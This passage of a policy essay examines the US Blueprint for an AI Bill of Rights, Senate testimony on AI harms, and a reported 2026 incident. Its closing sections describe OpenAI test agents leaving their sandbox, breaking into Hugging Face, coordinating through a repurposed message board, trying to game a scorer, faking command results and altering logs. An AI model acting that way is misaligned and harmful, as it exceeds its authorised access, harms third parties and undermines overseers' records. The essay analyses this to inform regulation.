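A more plausible objection is that officials can pressure companies without passing a law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accused the Biden administration of relying on its "bully pulpit and jawboning tactics", in an interview excerpted in R Street Institute's *Experts warn of 'contradictions' in Biden administration's top AI policy documents*. Jawboning means pressing companies to do what the law doesn't require. A company that sells to the government might well comply. But persuasion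 becomes improper mainly when officials back it with threats, and the Blueprint contains no threats and has a legal notice under which companies may ignore it.

Two weeks after the release, the Chamber set out its objections in more detail in a letter to OSTP's new director, Arati Prabhakar (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Letter to Director Prabhakar, OSTP*, 2022). The best of its four complaints was about process. OSTP had formally requested evidence only on biometrics, which the Chamber said left an incomplete record on everything else. OSTP had also held panels and private meetings, including one with the Chamber, but meetings are a poor substitute for reading a draft and objecting to particular sentences.

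The Chamber also called the definition of "automated system" extremely broad. It is, but OSTP intended that and relied on the second part of its test to narrow the scope.

The Chamber's complaint about audits is weaker. It said that giving journalists and outside auditors full access to a system was "pointless" without agreed standards for auditing AI. But Obermeyer and colleagues, who found the racial bias in the hospital algorithm, needed data far more than a standard. Standards would make audits easier to compare, and a law that required audits would need some, but their absence is not a good reason to refuse access.

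Finally, the Chamber argued that OSTP had confused data privacy with AI. The two are different but often occur together. For example, a department store violated a teenager's privacy by using an algorithm to discover her pregnancy from her purchases.

### The letter from Lucas and Comer

After Republicans won control of the House of Representatives, they took up the complaint about process. On 20 January 2023, the House Science Committee's *Press Releases* announced a letter to Prabhakar from Frank Lucas, the committee's chairman, and James Comer, the Oversight Committee's chairman. Lucas and Comer accused the administration of giving conflicting guidance on AI. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP's AI Bill of Rights*, they asked 17 questions and wanted answers by the end of the month.

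Lucas and Comer wrote that the Blueprint conflicted "in numerous instances" with the AI Risk Management Framework, including on the definition of AI and the principles that make a system trustworthy. Congress had ordered the framework in 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, published it on 26 January 2023, a few days after the letter. Like the Blueprint, the framework is voluntary. It describes how an organisation can identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems.

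Alondra Nelson replied publicly at the launch of the NIST framework, with Lucas in the audience. In *Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2023), she called the NIST framework and the Blueprint "complementary frameworks". She said OSTP had advised NIST on its framework and NIST "was at the table" while OSTP wrote the Blueprint, which deals with one category of risk, threats to people's rights.

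Prabhakar later sent Lucas and Comer a written answer, which FedScoop obtained and reported on in *White House science adviser defends 'conflicting' AI frameworks released by Biden admin*. "These documents are not contradictory," she wrote. She argued that the Blueprint couldn't conflict with NIST's definition of AI because it didn't define AI. She added that both documents provide for protecting intellectual property when outsiders examine a system.

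Prabhakar was right about the definition. NIST defined an AI system as one that pursues objectives set by people and produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. OSTP defined automated systems more broadly. The two documents don't contradict each other, because a company could easily follow both by applying NIST's methods to its AI systems and the Blueprint's principles to all its software. FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe 'conflicting definitions' in NIST AI framework* added to the confusion by misquoting the Blueprint's term as "autonomous systems", which suggests something much more advanced than a spreadsheet.

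Nicole Foster, who worked on AI policy at Amazon's cloud business, told FedScoop that she saw inconsistencies between the documents but wasn't sure they mattered much, because neither was binding. She said the definition would really matter in a law that imposed duties or liability.

The dispute over definitions obscured a more important difference. NIST's framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. A lender could follow it carefully, find that its software wrongly rejects more Black applicants than white ones, and decide to accept that. OSTP started from what the applicant is entitled to expect, and would ask the lender to justify the disparity or remove it. This difference probably helps explain why the Chamber preferred NIST's approach, although it isn't a contradiction either.

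Lucas and Comer also said that NIST's process had been longer and much more rigorous. It had taken about 18 months, compared with the year they counted for OSTP. NIST had also published several drafts for comment, while OSTP had published none. Neither Nelson, in her speech, nor Prabhakar, in the parts of her letter that FedScoop quoted, answered this point beyond saying that both bodies had consulted widely.

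Lucas wasn't satisfied, and told FedScoop that any discrepancy could confuse industry. In his *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas* (October 2023), he said that the White House was issuing "reports, bills of rights, and executive orders somewhat haphazardly" instead of building on NIST's work. He said he wasn't against regulating AI, only against doing it hastily.

### What OSTP could have done better

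OSTP could not have given the Blueprint legal force, extended the EEOC's powers to software vendors or made the Justice Department write rules for the police. It could have published a draft and chosen a more modest title. It could perhaps have written a narrower exception for law enforcement, although other agencies had to accept the text and might have refused.

The Blueprint could also have said more clearly who should do what. An expert who spoke to FedScoop anonymously complained that it doesn't distinguish between the companies that create AI systems and those that use them. In Dana's case, one company might have written the face-matching software while the state decided what to do when a match failed. OSTP generally addressed its expectations to designers, developers and deployers together, so each could assume that one of the others would do the testing. That is acceptable in a white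 paper, but legislators who borrowed its wording would have to divide up the duties before a court could enforce them.

Engler's most useful criticism was that the Blueprint has no list of next steps for OSTP or the White House, even though coordinating agencies is one of the few things OSTP has the authority to do. He suggested that the Blueprint could have identified obstacles that many agencies share, such as difficulty hiring data scientists or getting data from companies, and listed for Congress those that the agencies couldn't overcome.

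The inventory of the government's AI systems was another missed opportunity. The instructions required only each system's department, name and description, and almost every department stopped there. The public couldn't learn where the data came from, what the system predicted, whether people could opt out, or whether a contractor had built it. Venkatasubramanian agreed that the agencies had failed, and said that anyone who asks basic questions will get basic answers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already published a much more specific set of questions in 2021. The White House could have required agencies to answer them without a new law.

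## The Senate testimony: how AI systems fail and what Congress should require

On 8 March 2023 Venkatasubramanian asked Congress for a new law in testimony to the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, chaired by Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan. The committee oversees how the federal government runs, including how agencies buy and use software. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit that works on civil rights in digital technology, also testified, about jobs, housing, loans and benefits. Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, covered national security.

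### A hearing without Republicans

The hearing began with a quarrel over a fourth witness, according to its printed record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Republicans wanted to hear Jordan Peterson, a Canadian psychologist and author, by video link. Peters said his side had spent a month asking them for a witness and got Peterson's name at 8 p.m. on the Friday before the hearing. He said Peterson was welcome if, like everyone else, he came in person and gave the staff an interview first. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, standing in for Rand Paul, the committee's senior Republican, replied that he had joined the process only on the Thursday, that the technology for a video link was available, and that the majority had no business vetting the minority's witnesses. He called the objections a pretext and said no Republicans would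 attend.

Before he left, Johnson read out parts of Peterson's written statement, which was stricter in places than anything the three witnesses proposed. Peterson thought machines should never have the authority to "ticket, try, punish" people, and that making false digital likenesses of living people should be a serious crime. The quarrel was therefore about procedure, and Peterson might have agreed with Venkatasubramanian on much. But it did affect who asked questions at the hearing. Rick Scott, the only other Republican the record lists as present, asked nothing, so every question came from a Democrat or from Kyrsten Sinema, who had left the party three months earlier. Nobody asked Venkatasubramanian what his proposals would cost.

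### The argument for guardrails

Put together from his written and spoken testimony, his argument for a law runs like this:

1. Machine-learning systems are "algorithms for making algorithms". Nobody writes the final rule, so nobody knows for sure whether it works, or why.
2. People who don't know how a system works don't know when it fails either.
3. Systems already in use do fail, and people suffer for it.
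4. Drugs, cars and planes can also hurt people, and they have guardrails that prevent the worst failures while people still enjoy the benefits.
5. Congress should therefore require guardrails for AI, in companies as well as in government.

He illustrated the second step with a program that looks for cancer in tissue scans. He said it might send a sick patient home or put a healthy one through harmful treatment, and "we would not be able to tell the difference." That claim is too strong, because a hospital can compare the program's answers with later diagnoses without knowing how the program works. The researchers in Michigan found the faults in the sepsis program this way. But somebody has to make the comparison, and a company that sells the program may prefer not to. The second step is therefore an argument for compulsory testing, and it applies to simple programs as well as opaque ones.

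For the third step, Venkatasubramanian quoted the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had called much of what companies sell as AI "snake oil", and a paper by Deb Raji and colleagues, who wrote that deployed AI systems "often do not work". The paper relied on case studies of failures, which can't show how often systems fail. Venkatasubramanian's own cases have the same limitation, since journalists, campaigners and researchers found them by looking for failures. But the case for regulating AI doesn't depend on most systems failing, just as the case for car safety laws doesn't depend on most cars being dangerous.

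The comparison with drugs, cars and planes is a good argument for rules but a weaker one for a single law. Each of those products has its own regulator and its own tests, even though cars and planes both have engines. If anything, the comparison favours Engler's approach of leaving the rules to each sector's agency, although Congress could set general duties and let the agencies choose the tests.

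### Cameras, tax audits and exams

Venkatasubramanian told the senators about several ways AI systems fail. They can draw the wrong conclusion from data, as with the delivery-van cameras that the Blueprint also mentions. Vice's *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021) describes a driver in Los Angeles whose camera told him to "maintain safe distance" whenever another car cut in front of him. The camera may well have measured the gap correctly. The mistake was blaming the driver behind for a short gap, and a more accurate camera would not have fixed that.

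Systems can also fail because of faulty data. As examples, Venkatasubramanian cited the health-cost algorithm and a system that led the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, to audit Black taxpayers more often than others "for no apparent reason". The research behind the tax example is strong, but it doesn't support the phrase "no apparent reason". *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) had given several reasons for the disparity two months before the hearing.

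The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from taxpayers' names and neighbourhoods, and checked the method on people whose race they knew from other records. They used data on about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. In the later version of the paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Only 0.54% of all returns were audited, so the difference comes to about one extra audit for every 100 Black taxpayers.

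Much of the disparity arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers that the government makes through the tax system. The IRS selected these claimants largely by computer, and its main program looked for people who had received too much credit. It was not looking for the people who had underpaid the most tax. An invented example shows the difference:

| | Ann | Ben |
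|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the return | Hides business income | Claims a child who lives elsewhere |
| Credit received in error | $1,500 | $3,500 |
| Other tax unpaid | $4,500 | $0 |
| Total lost to the government | $6,000 | $3,500 |

A program built to find wrongly paid credits picks Ben, and one built to find all unpaid tax picks Ann. Elzayn and colleagues found that the claimants who underpaid the most tended to be people like Ann and were disproportionately not Black. Returns from Black claimants more often appeared to break the rules about children. The researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate other ways of selecting claimants. When they simulated selection by total unpaid tax, Black claimants were audited at a lower rate than other claimants.

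The main fault was therefore the choice of target, as with the hospital algorithm. Venkatasubramanian's label isn't entirely wrong, because the gap was larger than the difference in wrongly paid credits could explain. The researchers had some evidence that the available data, such as records of where children live, predicted mistakes better for some groups than for others. But cleaner data alone would have left much of the disparity, because officials had decided which kind of cheating to pursue. They had a practical reason, since audits like Ben's are cheap, while audits like Ann's cost more but bring in more money.

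In September 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, told Congress that internal work had confirmed the general findings. Werfel (2023) promised substantially fewer audits of these credits by mail and said the agency had already changed how its scoring program used information about where children live. Since then the IRS has lost just over a quarter of its examiners and uses more AI to select returns (Sahadi, 2026, *What are your chances of being audited now that the IRS is using AI?*, CNN). It isn't clear how these changes have affected the disparity.

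A system can also fail when it is built with data from one group and used on another. Venkatasubramanian's example was software that watches students through a webcam during online exams and flags suspicious behaviour. The National Disabled Law Students Association worried that it would flag people who need longer breaks or who use screen readers or dictation software. If the software treats an absence of more than five minutes as suspicious because few students in its data were away that long, it will flag every break taken by a student whose condition requires ten-minute breaks.

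This is his least well-supported case. The association expressed a concern, and he gave no figures for how often the software flagged disabled students. It is also unclear whether training data was the problem, because a programmer who wrote a five-minute limit into the software would have caused the same harm. Testing the software with disabled students would reveal the fault either way.

### The feedback loop in policing

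Errors can also grow when a system's output becomes its input. Venkatasubramanian told the senators about an algorithm that kept sending police to neighbourhoods they already visited regularly, even where crime was not highest. He had worked on the mathematics of this problem with Sorelle Friedler and other colleagues, and in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) they modelled it with an urn of coloured balls.

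Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods, A and B, with the same amount of crime. An urn holds 60 red balls for A and 40 blue balls for B, because the police used to patrol A more. Each morning the police draw a ball, put it back and spend the day in the neighbourhood it represents. If they find a crime, they add a ball of the same colour. They find one on half of their visits to each neighbourhood.

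After 1,000 days, the police will on average have made 600 visits to A and 400 to B, and found 300 crimes in A and 200 in B. The urn now holds 360 red balls and 240 blue ones, which is still 60% red. The police have recorded 500 more crimes but learned nothing about where crime is, because they only record crimes where they go. In any one city, luck may move the red share a few points early on, but the share does not tend to return to half. A police chief looking at the records would see 50% more crime in A and conclude that the patrols were in the right place.

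The loop gets worse if the neighbourhoods really do differ. Say the police find a crime on 60% of visits to A and 50% of visits to B. If the urn holds *a* red balls and *b* blue ones, new balls arrive on average in the ratio

0.6*a* : 0.5*b*, or 1.2*a* : *b*.

The share of red is always higher among the new balls than in the urn, so the urn's red share keeps rising. In the long run it approaches 100%, although patrols assigned in proportion to crime would spend only about 55% of their time in A. The model counts the extra crime in A twice, since police find more there on each visit and also make more visits.

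Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no access to the inside of the prediction software. When the police find a crime, they draw a second ball, and record the crime only if that ball has the other colour. If the urn is 80% red, they record 20% of the crimes they find in A and 80% of those they find in B. New balls then arrive in the ratio

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 : 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.096 : 0.080,

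which is the true ratio of 6 to 5. The same thing happens at any other starting share, because the terms for visits and recording cancel out. The urn therefore settles at about 55% red. Crimes that residents report themselves also help, since people call the police wherever the patrols happen to be. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the loop but don't remove it without a correction.

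The mathematics is sound, but the model leaves a lot out. Patrols may deter crime, and police chiefs can overrule the software. The correction also assumes that a visit to A and a visit to B are equally likely to uncover a crime of the same kind. If officers search more people in A, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime there.

Evidence from real cities is mixed. One of the two studies Venkatasubramanian cited, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016), simulated what a commercial algorithm would have done with Oakland's records of drug crimes, rather than studying patrols the algorithm had directed. A randomised trial in Los Angeles by P. Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when police followed the algorithm and days when they followed a human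 analyst. Two of the three researchers had founded the company that sold the algorithm. The result also doesn't rule out a feedback loop, because the analysts worked from past crime records too, so both methods could have had the same bias.

Venkatasubramanian's remaining kind of failure was opacity, for which he used the Idaho benefits formula.

### Six requirements

The law that Venkatasubramanian proposed would contain six requirements:

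1. **Testing.** Independent testers would check whether a system is safe, whether it works and whether it discriminates, both before release and regularly afterwards.
2. **Responsibility.** For any system that affects people, it would be clear who oversees it and who has the authority to act.
3. **Risks.** Whoever uses a system would set out the harm it could do in that particular setting, and how they plan to reduce it.
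4. **Openness.** People would know when an algorithm is in use and why it produced a particular decision.
5. **Human help.** There would be an alternative to the automated system "wherever reasonable", and a person to turn to when it fails.
6. **Reporting.** Organisations would have to report on all of the above.

Most of this comes from the Blueprint, with some useful changes. The second requirement addresses the Blueprint's failure to specify who does what. The sixth would let a regulator notice that a company had skipped the other five. Data privacy is missing from the written list, but Venkatasubramanian said when he spoke that systems should be "limited and careful" in using personal data, so he probably hadn't changed his mind about it.

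In his list, he left Congress to decide how large a disparity a system may have, how to punish companies that break the rules, and whether a tester paid by the company counts as independent. Leaving these details out is reasonable in a few pages of testimony, but companies and civil rights groups would fight over them.

The tax case shows how the requirements could conflict with legitimate secrecy. The IRS doesn't reveal how it selects returns, because people who knew the method could use it to cheat. Under the fourth requirement, Ben could ask why the computer picked him, and a full answer would help the next person avoid being picked. But the IRS did give outside researchers its data, and gave some of them confidential information about how it selects returns, which is how they found the disparity. Congress could require full access for independent testers and a more limited explanation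 for the taxpayer.

Venkatasubramanian also wanted Congress to pay for sociotechnical research, in which computer scientists work with people from the social sciences and humanities to study how technologies work in real institutions. He called it the most effective way to find problems and propose solutions. When Senator Jacky Rosen asked about skills, he suggested bringing back the Office of Technology Assessment, whose experts advised Congress until it lost its funding in 1995.

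### A model agency and its overseers

Peters asked him what a truly accountable AI system would look like inside a federal agency. Venkatasubramanian said that well before the purchase, the agency would consult the people the system would affect and their advocates, and specify one task for the system so that nobody could quietly reuse it for another. The seller would have to show that the system works for that task and explain what the seller had done about disparities between groups. The agency would not give the seller people's data, except for development and under tight control.

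Once the system was running, staff who know the subject would supervise it, because they can tell when an answer looks wrong. The agency would retest it regularly, in case the people or circumstances it deals with had changed. The seller would also supply tools to explain the system's results. Venkatasubramanian named the Department of Health and Human Services as an agency that was doing well, partly because of its inventory of AI systems. It was the only agency that had given the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) a useful answer about legal powers over AI.

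When Peters asked who should hold agencies to these practices, Venkatasubramanian said the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and its new Office of Technology would oversee companies, if Congress gave them the resources. OMB and the national AI office that Congress had created would supervise the government's own systems.

The FTC is a sensible choice because it already polices unfair and deceptive business practices in most of the economy. But its main statute leaves out banks and most non-profit organisations, so it doesn't cover many of the lenders, hospitals and universities whose systems worried Venkatasubramanian. Congress would have to widen the FTC's powers or give some of the work to other regulators, because more money wouldn't solve that problem.

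OMB has since used its authority. Its April 2025 rules gave agencies a year to adopt safeguards for high-impact AI, including a written assessment of each system's purpose, data and effects. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* describes a 2026 review of five such systems that help the IRS choose its cases, conducted by the Treasury inspector general who monitors the agency. Two had no written assessment, and the IRS had assessed the other three under older guidance.

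Four of the five systems also had no documents showing that anyone had tested the quality of their data. IRS staff said they had done the checks, but FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that managers had not made it a priority to record or standardise them. Without those records, an outsider can't tell whether the checks were good enough. This was more than three years after Venkatasubramanian had cited the agency's audits to the Senate as an example of failure, and over a year after the agency had received a binding instruction. The inspector general did find the gaps, and the IRS agreed to complete the assessments by November 2026.

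### Can software read emotions?

Peters also asked about affective computing (mistranscribed in the printed record as "effective computing"), in which software tries to work out what people feel from their faces, voices or movements. Venkatasubramanian said no science supports inferring people's inner states from external features. "It just does not work," he said, and he called most claims for it "completely bogus".

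The best-known review of the evidence mostly supports him. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), concluded that people express the same emotion in very different ways, and that one expression can go with several emotions. Barrett has said that angry people scowl less than 30% of the time. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

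Suppose that 100 of 1,000 job applicants are angry during a video interview and 30 of those 100 scowl. Another 90 applicants scowl for some other reason. Even software that detected every scowl perfectly, if it reported each one as anger, would be wrong about 90 of the 120 people it flagged and would miss 70 of the 100 angry ones.

"No basis" is still an exaggeration, because faces do carry some information. Alan Cowen and colleagues analysed six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tend to occur in similar situations across the world (*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, 2021). But you can know that people usually smile at weddings without knowing whether a particular guest is happy.

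Newer language models that can interpret pictures don't settle whether AI can tell what people feel from their faces either. In a 2024 study by Zohar Elyoseph and colleagues, GPT-4 did about as well as people at naming mental states from photographs of eyes. The correct answers in that test are the words that human judges agreed on, and nobody asked the people in the photographs what they felt. A model can therefore score well by predicting what observers will say about a face, even if it is no better than they are at identifying what the person felt.

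Venkatasubramanian's answer is therefore right about the uses that matter most for a law, such as judging an applicant or student by their face, but too sweeping as a statement about the science. EU legislators cited doubts about the scientific basis of emotion recognition as one reason for the AI Act's ban on systems that infer emotions at work and in education. The ban has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

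### The objection from R Street, and what Congress did

With the Republicans absent, the main argument against new rules came in a written statement from the R Street Institute. Thierer (2023) argued in *Statement for the Record on "Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Opportunities"* that the United States leads in digital technology because entrepreneurs don't need permission to try things, while heavy regulation has left the EU with few technology firms of its own. He noted that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies by market value were American. He wanted the government to judge AI by its results and leave its design alone, to use existing laws before adding new ones, and to bring companies and others together to agree on best practice. He thought no fixed rule could anticipate what AI would look like even a few months later.

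The figures don't show that regulation made the difference. Thierer also credited American universities, skilled immigrants and foreign investment, and the EU differs from the United States in all of these. His point about speed is stronger, since a statute that listed the dangers of chatbots in March 2023 would have needed constant revision. But Venkatasubramanian's six requirements don't name a technique or a product, so a duty to test a system for its intended use needn't go out of date when the system changes.

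Thierer and Venkatasubramanian were closer than they seem on judging AI by its results, because testing whether a system works and whom it harms is a way of measuring results. Thierer warned against making AI "perfectly transparent or explainable before anything launches", but Venkatasubramanian had not asked for anything that strict. They differed over whether testing should be compulsory and whether it should happen before people get hurt.

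A case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid partly supports both of them. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC said that it wrongly flagged customers, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In December 2023 the FTC banned the company from using the technology for five years. It did this without a new AI law, as Thierer would have predicted. But Rite Aid had used the system from 2012 to 2020, so the ban came too late for the people staff had followed around the shop or asked to leave. A rule that required testing first might have spared them. Existing laws are also less effective when victims don't know that software was involved, which is often the case.

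Congress has so far done more or less what Thierer wanted. Venkatasubramanian listed for the senators four AI laws it had passed before the hearing, which deal with research, the training of federal staff and the government's own use of AI. In 2024 Peters and a Republican colleague, Thom Tillis, proposed the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have required agencies to assess the risks of an AI system before buying or using it. The committee approved the bill that July, but Congress didn't pass it.

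The clearest new protection is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a rule the FTC enforces. The law helps victims of the fake-nude apps that the Blueprint described, but it applies only after someone publishes or threatens to publish an image, and it doesn't require anyone to test the software. No general federal law yet makes private companies meet Venkatasubramanian's six requirements.

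## Present harms and more capable AI: the answer on AGI

At the end of the March 2023 hearing, Peters asked all three witnesses what risks artificial general intelligence (AGI) would bring and how likely it was in the near future. AGI is a hypothetical AI system that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. "AGI does not keep me up at night," Venkatasubramanian replied.

Venkatasubramanian worried about people going to jail because a machine-learning system had made an error, and said it would be the same problem if "some fancy AGI" made the error. He expected the harms from more powerful systems to be no different from those people already suffer, calling the new tech "like the old tech, just supercharged." He therefore thought that rules made for present harms would adjust as the technology improved, and that the committee was right to spend its time on them. In his written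 statement, he also rejected the idea that AI is about to cause "the downfall of humanity."

He called this a bet and admitted that prediction is hard. Nobody doubted that software would keep sending the wrong people to jail, but to set the other dangers aside, he had to hold that more capable systems would bring no new kind of harm. That is a very strong claim, because one clear example would refute it. Nearly all his examples were of wrong decisions about people, which is the area he studies. When Senator Rosen asked him earlier in the hearing how AI could help detect malicious software, he passed the question to Matheny, who he said knew far more about national security.

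Givens was more cautious. She declined to estimate the odds of AGI, and said that advanced systems would raise "many of the issues" that people already face. She said government agencies could not yet respond properly to the harm AI was doing in daily life, so they had to get the fundamentals right before they could think about the next generation of problems. Her argument holds even if some later harms turn out to be new, because it is about which problems to address first.

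Matheny said he didn't know whether AGI was near or far. He recommended steps that would be worth taking in either case, including standards backed by third-party tests or audits and controls on where large amounts of computing hardware go. Peters wanted to look ahead because Congress usually waits for a technology to cause trouble before regulating it, and he feared that AI was moving too fast for that.

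### Matheny's warnings

In his written testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) listed new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and advanced biological weapons among the dangers the country was unprepared for. He told Senator Maggie Hassan that the models that write poems can also write programs, so many more people might be able to carry out cyberattacks that once only a government could. Defenders can use the same tools, and he didn't know whether they or the attackers would gain more.

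He said AI had helped solve a hard problem about the shapes of proteins and could do a great deal for medicine. But he feared the same progress would help a hostile state design pathogens more destructive than natural ones.

These dangers don't fit Venkatasubramanian's pattern. A program that sends the wrong person to jail has failed, but one that helps somebody build a weapon has done what its user asked, and it could pass tests of whether it works and whether it discriminates. The Blueprint did recognise that a working product can be dangerous, citing apps that make fake nudes. But its protections of notice, explanation and appeal to a human reviewer don't help people in an epidemic caused by a biological weapon.

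Matheny therefore proposed different measures. He wanted the government to consider tracking high-performance computing hardware and its uses, to spend more on biodefence, and to be especially cautious about the open release of language models that people could misuse. A government can count chips because they are physical objects, but counting them gives it little control over a model that someone has already trained and copied.

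Matheny and Venkatasubramanian agreed on audits. Matheny told Peters that federal agencies could require the AI they buy to meet safety standards, with outside auditors checking compliance. The government would not be the main customer, but he thought companies would find it simplest to make all their products comply.

### An attack that nobody ordered

The best test so far of whether stronger systems bring new harms came in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, programs that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Each agent was supposed to break into practice software inside a closed environment and retrieve a hidden code. Instead, without instructions from any person, agents found ways onto the internet, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models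 and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

The agents had also turned an internal store of software packages into a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. Matheny had told the Senate in 2023 that AI lacks the usual signs investigators use to trace an attack or tell an accident from deliberate misuse.

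OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report working at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. The most common reason for attacking, according to the agents' written reasoning, was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Many already had the hidden code, but they had read online that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

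Venkatasubramanian could fairly say that much of this is familiar. The hospital algorithm predicted cost, although the hospital cared about illness. OpenAI wanted honest solutions, but its training rewarded agents for passing tests, and some of the rewarded behaviour was cheating. He had also told the Senate that errors grow when one system's output becomes another's input. In July, one agent held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it treated the message as permission.

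The choice of test questions seems to have made matters worse. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Per task, an unsolved one was therefore far more likely to come up there:

(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47 times.

Some of these tasks may have had no solution, and the agents rarely gave up. It would be ordinary good practice to check that each task is possible and to reward an agent for stopping when it isn't. But a company that wants to know a model's limits also needs tasks that no model has solved yet.

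### Is it the same kind of harm?

When a benefits office decides to use a program on its claimants, the program can harm some of them by getting their cases wrong. But nobody decided to use OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Hugging Face hadn't applied for anything, so there was no decision to explain or appeal. The attack is more like a dangerous animal escaping than a clerk making a mistake, and the usual rule for dangerous animals is that the keeper must contain them.

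The agents also interfered with the evidence. Greenblatt reports that agents deliberately faked command results in at least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of those the investigators had. Agents also tried to alter their activity logs. The fakes were all trial runs that a reader could easily spot, the agents didn't manage to change the source of the transcripts, and they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Still, they could attempt to tamper with records, which Idaho's benefits formula could not. Testing, explanation and reporting all depend on records, so a system that can falsify its own records weakens all three.

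NDTV's *Rogue Agents No Longer A Theory. World Must Regulate Agentic AI Now*, an opinion piece, calls such behaviour "a new paradigm of risk". That overstates how new the causes are, since badly chosen rewards are an old problem, but it describes the harm more accurately than Venkatasubramanian's "no different" did. A more modest version of his claim still holds, namely that familiar design faults will cause much of the trouble even when it takes a new form.

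### Would his guardrails have helped?

Monitoring probably would have given warning of the attack. OpenAI had programs that read a model's written reasoning and raise an alarm, but did not run them on these tests. The company says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may overstate how well monitoring would have worked at the time, because OpenAI improved it after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Such monitors also rely on the written reasoning being accurate, which Anthropic's experiment with hints gives reason to doubt.

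Nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim about the monitor. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well its safeguards worked. It also limited them to seven days in July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out, although agents had been using message boards since May. METR has since argued for broader inquiries into whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

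The case for clear responsibility is stronger. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In 2023, Venkatasubramanian asked for much the same thing, "clear lines of responsibility and authority" for AI systems.

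His demand for testing fits less well, because the harm happened during a test. He wanted evaluation before and after deployment, and oversight of "AI deployments that impact people." The agents ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A company's lawyer would argue that most of his six requirements did not apply to the model yet, and the Blueprint's two-part test would allow a similar argument.

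An independent tester who saw only the finished product might also have missed the problem. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. Legislators could address this by extending the duties to internal research and testing. The amendment would be easy, but Venkatasubramanian had said he wasn't worried about the rules going out of date, and this rule would have needed changing within about three years.

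Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, an opinion piece, makes perhaps the best case that ordinary rules can cover agents. It proposes that controls should increase with an agent's authority. An agent that can spend money or change live systems would need human approval and strict logging, while one that summarises memos would need much less. It contrasts this with a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban systems that surpass human cognition, which would invite years of argument over definitions. The Blueprint avoided defining AI for the same reason. But authority can be harder to observe than the article claims. It says a system "either can or cannot" reach a database, yet OpenAI wrongly thought its agents could not reach the internet. A regulator would have to ask what an agent might do if it broke out, which depends on how capable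 it is.

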